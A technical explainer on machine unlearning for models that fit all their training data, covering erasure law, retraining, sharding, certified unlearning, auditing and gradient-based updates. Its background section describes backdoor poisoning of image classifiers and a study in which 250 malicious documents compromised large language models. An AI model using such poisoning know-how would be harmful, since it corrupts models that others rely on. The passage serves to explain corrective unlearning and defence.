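# Exact and approximate machine unlearning when the model must still fit the retained data

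## Background: deletion requests, retraining and models that fit all their data

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that it resembles one trained without certain records, such as photographs, medical files, web pages or rows of a spreadsheet. Deleting those records and training a new model on the rest achieves this, and for a small model there is rarely a reason to do anything else. Retraining a large model can be very expensive, so researchers look for ways to edit the existing model.

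Another difficulty is that many large models fit all their training records exactly. Such a model already fits the retained records before any deletion, so a good fit to them is no evidence that it has unlearned the deleted ones. A further condition is needed to identify the model that training on only the retained records would have produced.

### Why people want records removed

Privacy law prompted much of the early work. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to have an organisation erase personal data about them. The right applies on six grounds, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, and has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some scientific research. California has a similar law. The EDPB, the board that brings together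 Europe's data protection authorities, counts erasure among the most frequently exercised GDPR rights. In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle this right, and 764 organisations responded.

Authorities can also act without a deletion request. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), an authority that finds a developer used personal data unlawfully may order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If that is not possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. In judging proportionality, the authority may consider what the developer can do to repair the damage, and the board gives retraining as an example. A developer that cannot repair the damage could therefore have to erase the model.

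The other common reason for deleting data is that the data are wrong. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of wrong data on image classifiers. In one experiment, they swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs, as a confused annotator might. In the other, they poisoned the data by adding a white patch covering 0.3% of the pixels to the bottom right of some training images and relabelling those images as class zero. A model trained on them learns to misclassify images that carry the patch. Attackers may not need many poisoned records. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 malicious documents compromised language models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the larger models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

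### What training leaves behind

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. It takes an input and returns an output, the prediction. Suppose a shop wants to work out the price of an apple, $\theta_1$, and the price of a pear, $\theta_2$, from old receipts. For a basket of $x_1$ apples and $x_2$ pears, the model's prediction of the total is

$$f(\theta, x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2.$$

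Training searches for parameters that bring the model's predictions close to the recorded answers, or labels. The loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels, often as the squared difference averaged over the records. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Gradient descent starts from some initial parameters, then repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a small step in the opposite direction until the loss stops falling.

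Suppose a receipt for an apple and a pear has a total of 4 euros. The loss is $(4-\theta_1-\theta_2)^2$ and its gradient is $-2(4-\theta_1-\theta_2)\,(1,1)$. If both prices start at zero, the gradient is $(-8,-8)$. With a step size of 0.1, the prices move to $(0.8, 0.8)$, then to $(1.28, 1.28)$, and eventually settle at $(2,2)$. If there is also a receipt for a single apple at 3 euros, gradient descent on both receipts ends at $(3,1)$, the only pair of prices that fits both. A neural network trains in much the same way, but it may have billions of parameters, and its formula passes the input through many layers of simple units.

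After training, the model computes its predictions from the two prices alone, without using the receipts. If the shop shreds the receipt for the single apple, the model still has a price of 3 euros for an apple, which is exactly the total on that receipt. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about face recognition in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, where deleting a user's stored photographs does not remove their influence from the model.

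In a large network, nobody can read the deleted record off a single parameter this way. The EDPB nonetheless considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters in mathematical form, and that someone may be able to extract them. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, therefore treats requests about the training dataset separately from requests about the model. Finding a person's data in a dataset is a fairly ordinary problem, but in a neural network many small updates spread each record's contribution through the parameters, and methods for tracing it are still being researched.

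### Retraining from scratch

The full training data $D$ consists of the forget set $D_f$, which holds the records whose influence must be removed, and the retained set $D_r$, which holds the rest. Retraining from scratch means discarding the trained parameters and running the original training procedure on $D_r$ alone. The result is the retraining reference. Training usually involves randomness, for example in the initial parameters and the order of the records, so this reference is often a distribution of models.

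Retraining without the forget set produces a model that contains no information from it, so *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) calls retraining the ideal but computationally demanding "gold standard". *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) observed that for many standard models, retraining was the only way to remove a person's data completely. It also introduced two deletion algorithms for $k$-means clustering, which sorts points into $k$ groups around central points. Across six datasets, these algorithms were on average more than 100 times as efficient as retraining, but $k$-means has a simple structure that neural networks lack.

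The computing cost of retraining also matters legally. CNIL regards retraining as the most effective answer to a request about a model, and lets developers retrain periodically so that one run covers many requests. Developers ordinarily have one month to answer a request, with a possible extension of two months. If retraining would be disproportionate, they can filter the system's outputs instead, although this leaves the data inside the model. CNIL gives the example of a public figure who asks to be erased from a large language model trained on public sources, a request the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. But if an insurance model reveals how a particular person's claim was settled, CNIL says the developer must in principle offer some solution.

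Retraining also requires the retained data, which the developer may no longer have. Under the same guidance, an organisation that cannot identify the people in its dataset need not keep the data just to be able to retrain. Researchers therefore study methods that need less of the retained data. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026), for example, assumes access to the trained model, the forget set and only a small subsample of the retained set.

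Retraining can fail to remove the effects of bad data. A person who asks for erasure identifies the records in question, whereas a developer cleaning up after an attack has usually found only some of the poisoned ones. The rest stay in $D_r$, and the new model is trained on them. Goel and colleagues manipulated 1% of the training data and found that retraining did not remove the harm even when they had identified 80% of the manipulated records. One existing method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the white-patch backdoor with only 10% identified, but it reduced overall accuracy considerably and failed completely on the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues call this problem *corrective unlearning*. It is a different task, and closeness to the retraining reference is the wrong measure of success in it. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) takes the same view.

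### One best model or many

Suppose the shop had used a cruder model with one parameter, a single price for any piece of fruit. It has three receipts, each for one piece, with totals of 1, 3 and 8 euros. No single price fits all three, and the average squared loss has a unique minimum at their mean, 4. Deleting the 8-euro receipt moves the unique minimum to 2. The best price changes because the model is too small to fit its data. At the old price of 4, the gradient of the loss on the two retained receipts is 4, so lowering the price toward 2 improves the fit.

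This is the underparameterised case, and in the standard theory its loss has exactly one minimiser. Having few parameters does not guarantee this by itself. A small neural network can have several equally good settings, if only because swapping two of its internal units leaves every prediction the same. Theorists usually guarantee a unique minimiser by assuming a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, most unlearning theory still concerns convex losses and models with few parameters relative to the data.

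Go back to the shop's two-price model and delete the receipt for the single apple. What remains is one equation in two unknowns,

$$\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 4.$$

Prices of $(2,2)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0.5,3.5)$ satisfy it, as do infinitely many others. Each interpolates the retained set, meaning that its prediction equals the label on every record there. A model is overparameterised when it has enough parameters for many different settings to interpolate its training data. Large neural networks are often overparameterised even before any deletion.

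But the old prices, $(3,1)$, are also on the list. They have zero loss on the retained receipt, which is the lowest possible. The loss gradient there is $(0,0)$, so gradient descent on the retained set, started from the trained model, never changes the prices. If "unlearned" meant only "has the lowest possible loss on $D_r$", the shop could return the trained model unchanged and it would count as unlearned, even though it still contains the deleted total. Block and colleagues reject that definition for this reason.

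The loss gradient is zero, but the prediction gradient is $(1,1)$, because raising either the apple price or the pear price by a cent raises the predicted total for the retained basket by a cent. The prediction gradient therefore still shows which price changes would disturb the fit.

### Norm, orthogonality and projection

If we plot the apple price on the horizontal axis and the pear price on the vertical axis, each setting of the model is a point. The settings that fit the retained receipt form a straight line from $(0,4)$ to $(4,0)$, and the trained model, $(3,1)$, is one point on that line.

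The norm of a point is its distance from the origin, $\|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2}$. The norm of $(3,1)$ is about 3.16. The point on the sloping line with the smallest norm is $(2,2)$, with norm about 2.83.

Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, if their inner product is zero. The inner product is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The retained receipt, for one apple and one pear, has the input $(1,1)$. The vector $(1,-1)$ is orthogonal to it, since $1 - 1 = 0$. Adding $(1,-1)$ to the prices raises the apple price by one euro and lowers the pear price by the same amount, so the predicted total for the retained basket does not change. Every move along the sloping line is a multiple of this vector. In a linear model, a change to the parameters preserves the fit if and only if it is orthogonal to every retained input.

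The span of a set of vectors is everything one can reach by adding together multiples of them. The span of $(1,1)$ alone is the diagonal line through the origin on which both prices are equal. Projecting a point onto a span means finding the nearest point in it, by dropping a perpendicular. From $(3,1)$ the perpendicular lands at

$$\frac{3\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 1}{1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 1}\,(1,1) = (2,2).$$

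The projection splits the trained model into a piece in the span of the retained basket and a piece orthogonal to it, $(3,1) = (2,2) + (1,-1)$. The orthogonal piece adds nothing to the prediction on the retained basket and is there only because of the deleted receipt. Removing it leaves $(2,2)$, the same prices that gradient descent found from the retained receipt alone.

Block and colleagues prove that for any linear regression with more parameters than records, projecting the smallest-norm solution for the full data onto the span of the retained inputs gives the smallest-norm solution for the retained data. They also show why the original model retains information about the forgotten records. Every loss gradient in such a regression is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent that starts at zero stays in their span. The solution it reaches generally depends on the forgotten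 inputs as well as the retained ones.

The equal prices for apples and pears result from starting at zero, since the retained receipt gives no evidence that they cost the same. If the shop had started at $(1,0)$, gradient descent on that receipt would have ended at $(2.5,1.5)$, which fits just as well but has a larger norm. So when many models interpolate, the retraining reference depends on the training procedure, and the smallest-norm model matches it only if the procedure favours small norms. In neural networks, the parameter settings that fit the data generally form a curved set, and a single projection may not land on it.

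### What a practitioner has to decide

A developer who receives a deletion request for a model that fits all its data must first decide what to guarantee. The guarantee might be that the resulting model has the same distribution as the retraining reference, that it is provably close to it, or only that it behaves like it on a set of tests. The choice depends partly on why the data is being deleted. A person exercising a legal right is owed a guarantee about the traces of their own records, whereas a developer removing poisoned data mainly wants correct predictions and may not need a privacy guarantee.

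The developer must then choose a target model, since infinitely many models fit the retained data. Block and colleagues choose the simplest, by a stated measure of simplicity such as the norm. Finding that model directly takes as much work as retraining, so the developer next decides which approximation to accept. That decision depends heavily on how much of the retained data is still available. Last, the developer checks the result, ideally against a model that was actually retrained, even if only at a smaller scale. A developer who hasn't chosen a target can still run tests, but has no particular model to compare the result with.

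## Choosing the guarantee: exact, certified approximate or behavioural

Exact unlearning guarantees that the new model has the same distribution as the retraining reference, while certified approximate unlearning comes with a proof that the two distributions are close. A behavioural goal covers only the model's performance on chosen inputs, and is often low accuracy or high loss on the forget set.

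### Exact unlearning

Let $\theta_{\text{re}}$ be a model drawn from the retraining reference and $\theta_{\text{un}}$ the model that an unlearning procedure returns. Unlearning is exact if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\theta_{\text{un}} \in S] = \Pr[\theta_{\text{re}} \in S].$$

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition and explains that it compares distributions instead of single models because networks trained on the same data may have different parameters, and those trained on different data may have identical ones.

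Exact unlearning takes little computation when a model depends on its data only through a sum. The shop with a single price for all fruit had receipts of 1, 3 and 8 euros, and its best price was their mean, 4. To delete the 8-euro receipt, the shop multiplies the mean by three, subtracts 8 and divides by two. The result is 2, the same as retraining would give, and the shop can find it without the other receipts. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) gives the mean as an example of perfect unlearning. This method does not work for neural networks because each training step depends on all the steps before it, so a developer cannot subtract one record's contribution at the end.

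Block and colleagues use "exact" in a different sense. Their "exact unlearning solution" is the simplest model that fits the retained set, defined as the solution to an optimisation problem. This single model matches the retraining reference only if the training procedure reliably finds the simplest model. "Constrained target" is a safer name for it, because a method can compute it perfectly without being exact in the distributional sense.

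### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the compute needed for exact unlearning in neural networks with a training method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer splits the training data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by voting. Each record affects only one model, so deleting a record means retraining only that model. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the parameters before each new slice. Retraining can then restart from the last save made before the deleted record was added.

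Sharded retraining is exact by construction because the new parameters are computed without the deleted record. The guarantee is that the result is equivalent to running the same sharded procedure on the retained data, not to training an ordinary network on all of that data. The developer has to choose sharding before training begins and accept any accuracy it loses, even if nobody ever requests a deletion.

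With $S$ shards and $R$ slices per shard, the best possible speed-up for a single request is $(R+1)S/2$, or 510 times for 20 shards of 50 slices. Measured gains were much smaller because simultaneous requests affect several shards. With this arrangement, Bourtoule and colleagues measured speed-ups of 4.63 times for 8 requests on the Purchase dataset and 2.45 times for 18 requests on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times, and top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's top five) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from pretrained networks reduced that loss to about two points, but the guarantee then does not cover the pretraining data. Sharding saves time only while the number of requests stays below about three times the number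 of shards.

A request that covers many records can touch most of the shards. Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, report that a typical request touches eight or nine of ten shards when records are assigned at random. Their method puts records that are likely to leave together in the same shard, which reduces the number to between two and five. It also uses distillation to recover some accuracy, training each affected model partly to imitate the predictions of the unaffected ones.

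Distillation weakens the guarantee. The retrained model still never receives a deleted record as input, but Deeraj S K and colleagues do not claim that its distribution equals the reference. Distillation also links shards. If model A has taught model B, deleting a record from A's shard requires retraining both. Deeraj S K and colleagues prove that retraining every model reachable through such links keeps deleted records out of the whole ensemble.

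The time saved is less clear. For an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one deletion took 81.2 minutes. Full retraining took eight to ten hours, but the initial sharded training, including setup, had taken only 66.1 minutes. On those figures, the developer could have retrained the whole ensemble in less time than the deletion took. Other methods based on SISA split the data by class or retrain only small add-on modules, according to Xue and colleagues.

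### Approximate unlearning with a certificate

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relax exact equality with two numbers taken from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a computation's output reveals about any one record. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. An unlearning procedure has an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ certificate if, for every set $S$ of models,

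$$\Pr[\theta_{\text{un}} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\theta_{\text{re}} \in S] + \delta,$$

$$\Pr[\theta_{\text{re}} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\theta_{\text{un}} \in S] + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. If instead $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, and 1% of retrained models would recognise a certain face, the probability that the unlearned model recognises it is at most $2.718 \times 0.01 + 0.00001$, or about 2.72%. By the other inequality, it is at least 0.37%. An outcome that never occurs after retraining has a probability of at most $\delta$, or one in 100,000, after unlearning.

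Both directions matter because, with only the upper limit, the unlearning procedure might never return some of the models that retraining returns 1% of the time. Anyone who saw one of those models would know that the unlearning procedure had not produced it.

Sekhari and colleagues use the same inequalities with a slightly different reference. They compare the unlearned model with what the unlearning procedure returns when given a model trained on the retained set and an empty deletion request. If the procedure ends by adding noise, the reference has the same noise. Training then needs no noise of its own, so the original model can stay accurate until the first deletion.

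A developer who trains with differential privacy meets the definition without an unlearning step, since the training already limits each record's influence. But the training has to hide every possible deletion in advance, which lowers accuracy. Sekhari and colleagues compared how many of $n$ records a model with $d$ parameters can lose before its accuracy on new data drops below a set level. For convex losses, ignoring constants and logarithms, differential privacy allows about $n/\sqrt{d}$ deletions and their own method about $n/d^{1/4}$. With 10,000 parameters, that is $n/100$ against $n/10$. Bourtoule and colleagues reject both approaches for deletion requests because, they argue, any $\varepsilon$ above zero may leave the record some influence.

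### Turning a distance into a certificate

A guarantee that drops the probabilities and requires only that the new parameters lie close to the retrained ones is too weak, because even a small difference can reveal the deleted data. Suppose the shop's model has a third price, for mangoes, and a customer asks the shop to delete the only receipt with a mango on it. Gradient descent from zero on the other receipts never changes the mango price, so retraining leaves it at exactly zero. If an unlearning method brings the price down to 0.01, the model is within a cent of the retrained one, but anyone who sees the 0.01 can tell that the original data included a mango. Guo and colleagues make the same point with a similar example.

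Random noise can hide what is left. Suppose someone has proved that the unlearned parameters lie within a distance $\gamma$ of the retrained ones. Sekhari and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to every parameter, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}.$$

For a distance of 0.01, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the square root is about 4.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.097. A mango price of 0.01 now reveals very little, because a retrained model with the same noise added would often have a similar price.

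The noise on each parameter is nearly ten times the distance it hides. In total, the noise moves a model with $d$ parameters by about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For a million parameters that is about 97, compared with a distance of 0.01 before adding noise.

Doikov and Koloskova (2026) prove a similar conversion from distance to certificate in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*. For the same inputs, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.198, roughly twice the earlier value. They point out that enough noise can certify almost any training procedure but may also erase what the model learned from the retained data. They therefore require the final model, including the noise, to stay close to the retrained one on average.

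### Why the proofs need a single best model

The difficult part is proving the distance. Sekhari and colleagues use a Newton step, which approximates the loss on the retained data by a bowl with the same slope and curvature at the trained parameters, and then jumps to the bottom of the bowl. When $m$ of $n$ records leave, they prove that the result lies within

$$\gamma = \frac{2ML^2m^2}{\lambda^3 n^2}$$

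of the retrained model. Here $L$ limits how steep each record's loss can be, $M$ limits how quickly its curvature changes, and $\lambda$ is the least curvature it has in any direction. Strong convexity means that $\lambda$ is above zero. For linear regression with squared loss and a penalty on large parameters, the curvature never changes, so $M = 0$ and the Newton step lands exactly on the retrained model.

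The bound is very sensitive to $\lambda$. If all three constants equal 1, the bound on the distance after deleting 7% of the records is about 0.01. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 raises the bound for the same deletion to about 10.

In an overparameterised model, $\lambda$ is zero. In the two-price shop, the loss is constant along the line of prices that fit the retained receipt, so it has no curvature in that direction and the bound is infinite. The Newton step also fails, because it multiplies the loss gradients of the deleted records by the inverse of the curvature. That inverse does not exist here, and the gradients are zero because the model fits the deleted records perfectly.

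A common fix is to add a penalty, such as $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$, which gives the loss curvature in every direction. The best model is then unique, but it generally no longer fits the retained data exactly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, both of the shop's best prices are about 1.95 euros, so the model predicts a total of 3.90 euros for the retained receipt instead of 4.

Later theory relaxes some of these assumptions. *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) does not require convexity. Its procedure continues optimising the trained model on the retained data, then adds noise. The proof assumes a smooth loss with a unique minimiser on the retained set. Training from scratch and continuing from the old model then both end near that minimiser, so noise can hide the remaining difference between the two models. Some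 nonconvex problems have a unique minimiser, including principal component analysis, which summarises data in fewer dimensions. The two-price shop does not have one, and continuing to optimise from $(3,1)$ leaves the prices there.

Allouah and colleagues also found that when the forget set is very different from the retained set, this approach can take longer than retraining, even to remove a single record. An outlier may have shifted the trained model so much that starting from it is worse than starting from a fresh model. They propose a training method that limits the influence of outliers.

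For smooth, strongly convex losses, Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, nearly settle how accurate certified unlearning can be. The smallest achievable excess error on new data, up to factors that depend on the loss, is

$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2 e^{-2\varepsilon/(d+2)}.$$

The same expression holds for retraining, without the exponential factor. For a model with 1,000 parameters and $\varepsilon = 1$, that factor is 0.998, so accepting an approximate guarantee barely improves accuracy. It begins to help only when $\varepsilon$ is about as large as the number of parameters, and $e^{\varepsilon}$ is then so large that the certificate guarantees almost nothing. At that point, the optimal algorithm from Regehr and colleagues usually returns a model close to the one trained on all the data, including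 the deleted records. The practical reason to accept a nonzero $\varepsilon$ is to save time. Regehr and colleagues also found an error in the accuracy analysis of Allouah and colleagues. The corrected analysis gives that method the same error rate as retraining, with a logarithmic saving in time.

Strong convexity is a doubtful assumption even for simple models once they have about as many parameters as records. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, show this for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large parameters. Scaling the inputs to keep each record's loss smooth makes its minimum curvature shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. They still certify a single noisy Newton step for penalised models of this size, but under a different guarantee, which requires that telling unlearned models from retrained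 ones be at least as hard as telling apart samples from two overlapping bell curves. Their result also requires the number of deletions to grow more slowly than the fourth root of the number of records.

Certificates exist for general neural networks. Deeraj S K and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Koloskova and others that fine-tunes a network on the retained data with added noise and makes no assumptions about the loss. Its certificate depends on the noise rather than on a unique minimiser, so the method could still erase useful information.

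### Behavioural aims and the dispute over the name

Much work on language models has a goal that is easier to measure, which is to change the model until it answers questions about the forget set wrongly or has a high loss on it. Retraining on only the retained data may not have either effect. Suppose the shop deletes a receipt for two apples and two pears, with a total of 8 euros, and keeps one for an apple and a pear, with a total of 4 euros. Any pair of prices that fits the retained receipt also gives 8 euros for the deleted one, so the model can get the deleted receipt wrong only if it gets the retained one wrong too.

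Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term "machine unlearning" should apply only when there is a precisely specified forget set and the aim is to match retraining, exactly or approximately. They would call anything else suppression, editing, refusal or something similar. For example, a request to forget Stephen King does not identify any training records. Somebody has to decide whether it covers his biography, his novels or the film adaptations.

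They also argue that low scores on the forget set are weak evidence of unlearning. Rephrasing a question or asking it in another language often brings the missing answer back, and a little extra training can too. What a model learned may also go well beyond the deleted examples. A model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems, for example, might later fail on those problems but keep the general skill it gained from them. Under the retraining standard, it may keep that skill only if a model trained without the solutions would also have it. Yoon and colleagues add that some researchers have used TOFU, a benchmark that comes with a retrained reference model, without making the comparison with that model.

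Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, take nearly the opposite view. They would choose a model that trained on a person's data but has a guarantee against revealing private information about that person over one that never trained on the data but may still reveal such information. They want unlearning to mean a statistical limit on how often the deployed model produces unwanted output.

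Alkhatib and colleagues object to the retraining standard partly because models with similar parameters can behave very differently. In the model $f(x) = abx$ with $a = 1000$, changing $b$ by 0.001 changes the output at $x = 1$ by 1. This is a good argument against guarantees that limit only the distance between parameters. They also apply it to certified indistinguishability, where it fails because the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ inequalities hold for every set of models, including the set of all models that print a particular person's address when asked. If such models are rare after retraining, they are also rare after unlearning, within the stated limits. Alkhatib and colleagues can fairly object that the reference may itself contain a lot of noise and so behave badly.

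Their other main objection, which is stronger, is that generative models sometimes reproduce copyrighted material that was never in their training data, and no guarantee based on retraining can prevent this. Their alternative builds on conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set a threshold so that, for instance, the correct label falls within the model's set of candidate answers at least 90% of the time. But such guarantees assume that new inputs resemble the held-out examples, and this assumption fails when someone chooses questions to extract deleted data.

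Which side is right depends on the request. Limiting outputs can leave the record's influence in the parameters, where the EDPB considers that personal data may remain. Output limits are therefore a poor substitute for removal when someone invokes a right to erasure, even if CNIL accepts output filters when retraining would be disproportionate. For a publisher who wants a model never to print a certain text, retraining may not be enough. Keeping the word "unlearning" for the retraining standard at least makes it clear whether a developer is offering removal or a limit on outputs.

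### What an auditor can check

The trained shop model has prices $(3,1)$. Suppose the shop changes nothing but tells the customer that it retrained without the deleted receipt, starting from $(2,0)$. Gradient descent on the retained receipt from that starting point ends at exactly $(3,1)$, so the customer cannot tell from the prices that the shop is lying.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a similar trick works on neural networks, even when the developer must hand over a full training log of the data, settings and parameters at each step. An auditor repeats every step and accepts it if the result is close enough to the logged parameters. To cheat, the developer finds each step that used the deleted record, searches the other data for a batch with nearly the same average gradient, and logs that batch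 instead. In the shop example, when the model's prices are both zero, a receipt for an apple and a pear at 4 euros has the gradient $(-8,-8)$. A batch of two other receipts, one for an apple at 8 euros and one for a pear at 8 euros, has the same average gradient.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the algorithm, not of the parameters it returns. A developer therefore needs a procedure that provably removes a record's influence, and evidence of having run it. For that evidence, they suggest verifiable computation, which covers methods for proving that a computer ran a stated program. Their argument means that nobody can confirm an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ certificate, or even exact unlearning, by inspecting one finished model. It does not refute the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition itself, which already describes a procedure.

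Behavioural tests do not solve this problem either. Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passes one test of unlearning and fails another, so a provider could report only the test the model passed.

Even exact unlearning can expose a deleted record to someone who holds both the old and the new model. For example, if the one-price shop's mean goes from 4 euros over three receipts to 2 euros over two, the deleted receipt's total must be $3 \times 4 - 2 \times 2 = 8$ euros.

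### Writing the guarantee down

A full specification should state:

- The reference. This means the exact training procedure, including how it chooses initial parameters, whether it uses shards, and whether it adds noise at the end.
- The distance from the reference, with numbers. "Close to retraining" could refer to the distribution of parameters, the distribution of outputs, or the average score on a test.
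- The performance required on the retained data. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same useless model satisfies exact unlearning perfectly. For an interpolating model, the natural measure is the retained-fit error, the gap between predictions and labels on the retained set.
- The cost in time, storage and access to data. The Newton method of Sekhari and colleagues does not need the training data at deletion time, but it stores a table of curvatures with $d^2$ entries. For a million parameters, that is about four terabytes at four bytes per entry.
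- The treatment of repeated requests. Guo and colleagues show that the worst-case error of their method grows in proportion to the number of removals, so noise that is just enough for one deletion is not enough for ten.
- The audit. The developer should say who can check that the procedure ran, and what evidence they will have.

For a model that fits all its data, the reference is usually the hardest of these to settle, because no unique minimiser identifies it.

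## Writing the target as the simplest model that fits the retained data

Suppose the shop is pricing apples, pears and mangoes from two receipts. One is for a single apple at 1 euro, so its input is $(1,0,0)$ and its label is 1. The other is for an apple and a pear at 3 euros, with input $(1,1,0)$ and label 3. Gradient descent from zero ends at prices of $(1,2,0)$, which fit both. A customer then asks the shop to delete the second receipt.

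The old prices still fit the retained receipt. So does every set of prices $(1,t,u)$, because a basket with no pears or mangoes costs the same whatever their prices are. But the pear price of 2 euros comes entirely from the deleted receipt, and anyone who adds it to the apple price can recover the deleted receipt's total. Of all the prices that fit the retained receipt, $(1,0,0)$ has the smallest norm. Gradient descent from zero on that receipt alone also converges to these prices.

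### Forgetting is different from fitting badly

At prices of $(1,0,0)$ the model predicts 1 euro for the deleted basket, a squared error of 4. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) aims to make this error large, defining the unlearned model as the one that minimises the retained loss minus the forget loss. In the shop, that problem has no solution. Prices of $(1,t,0)$ have a retained loss of zero and a forget loss of $(t-2)^2$, so a pear price of minus 100 euros gives a lower value than a price of zero, and minus 1,000 gives a lower value still. Retraining would never produce such prices, and it can even leave the forget loss at zero, as it did for the earlier shop that deleted a receipt for two apples and two pears.

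Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, prove that when records are deleted at random, the retrained model has the same expected loss on them as on any other new data. This is because the deleted records are independent draws from the same population as the retained ones, and the retrained model has never used them. If a retrained classifier gets 95% of new images right, it will, on average, get 95% of the deleted images right, so a method that pushes this figure down to 20% has moved away from retraining. The argument does not cover non-random deletions. For example, if the forget set is every picture of a cat, the retrained model will fail on all of them.

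### Why the loss gradient gives no direction

Many unlearning methods compute their update from gradients of the loss. The ones with the best theoretical support use influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model would change if some records were given less weight.

The derivation that Wu and colleagues give is short. At the trained parameters $\theta^*$ the loss on the full data has zero gradient, so the contributions of the retained and deleted records cancel. At the retrained parameters the retained loss has zero gradient by itself. If the retained gradient changes roughly linearly between those two points, the move from one to the other is

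$$d \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,H_r^{-1}\,\nabla J(\theta^*; D_f),$$

where $J(\theta; D_f)$ is the average loss on the forget set, $\rho$ is the fraction of records deleted, and $H_r$ is the matrix of curvatures of the average retained loss.

In the example of the shop with one price for all fruit and receipts of 1, 3 and 8 euros, the trained price was 4. At that price, the loss on the 8-euro receipt has a gradient of $-8$, the curvature is 2, and $\rho$ is one third. The formula gives a change of $\frac12\cdot\frac12\cdot(-8) = -2$, which lowers the price to 2, the same price that retraining gives.

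Block and colleagues show that this stops working once the model interpolates. They consider every update of the form

$$\theta^* - P_r \nabla J(\theta^*; D_r) + P_f \nabla J(\theta^*; D_f) + \xi,$$

where $P_r$ and $P_f$ are positive semidefinite matrices (they never turn a vector to point against itself) and $\xi$ is random noise with mean zero. Setting $P_r$ to zero and $P_f$ to a multiple of $H_r^{-1}$ gives the influence step. If $P_f$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the update is gradient ascent on the forget set, and using only the $P_r$ term gives a step of ordinary training on the retained set.

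Their Theorem 2.1 assumes that $\theta^*$ interpolates the full training data and that each record's loss is lowest when the prediction equals the label. Every update of this form then returns $\theta^* + \xi$, the trained model plus noise.

This follows because $\theta^*$ predicts every record perfectly, and no parameters can give a record a lower loss than a perfect prediction does. So $\theta^*$ minimises each record's loss, and since the loss is smooth, its gradient at $\theta^*$ is zero. The average gradients over $D_r$ and $D_f$ are therefore zero. Multiplying them by a matrix still gives zero, which leaves only $\theta^*$ and the noise.

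With squared loss, the reason is visible in the formula for one record's gradient,

$$2\,\bigl(f(\theta,x)-y\bigr)\,\nabla f(\theta,x).$$

For the deleted receipt, the prediction gradient $\nabla f$ is $(1,1,0)$, but the error that multiplies it is $3-3=0$. In the one-price shop, the error on the deleted receipt was 4 euros, and the influence step depended on that error.

Adding noise leaves the pear price at 2 euros on average, so unlearning still needs a direction in which to move the price. By the Gaussian formula of Sekhari and colleagues with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, hiding the pear price requires noise with a standard deviation of about 19 euros on every price, including the apple price, which was already correct.

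### Small errors and many steps

Theorem 2.1 covers a single update from a model that fits the data exactly. Trained networks usually still have small errors, and practical methods take many steps, so the outcome depends on the method and on where the errors come from.

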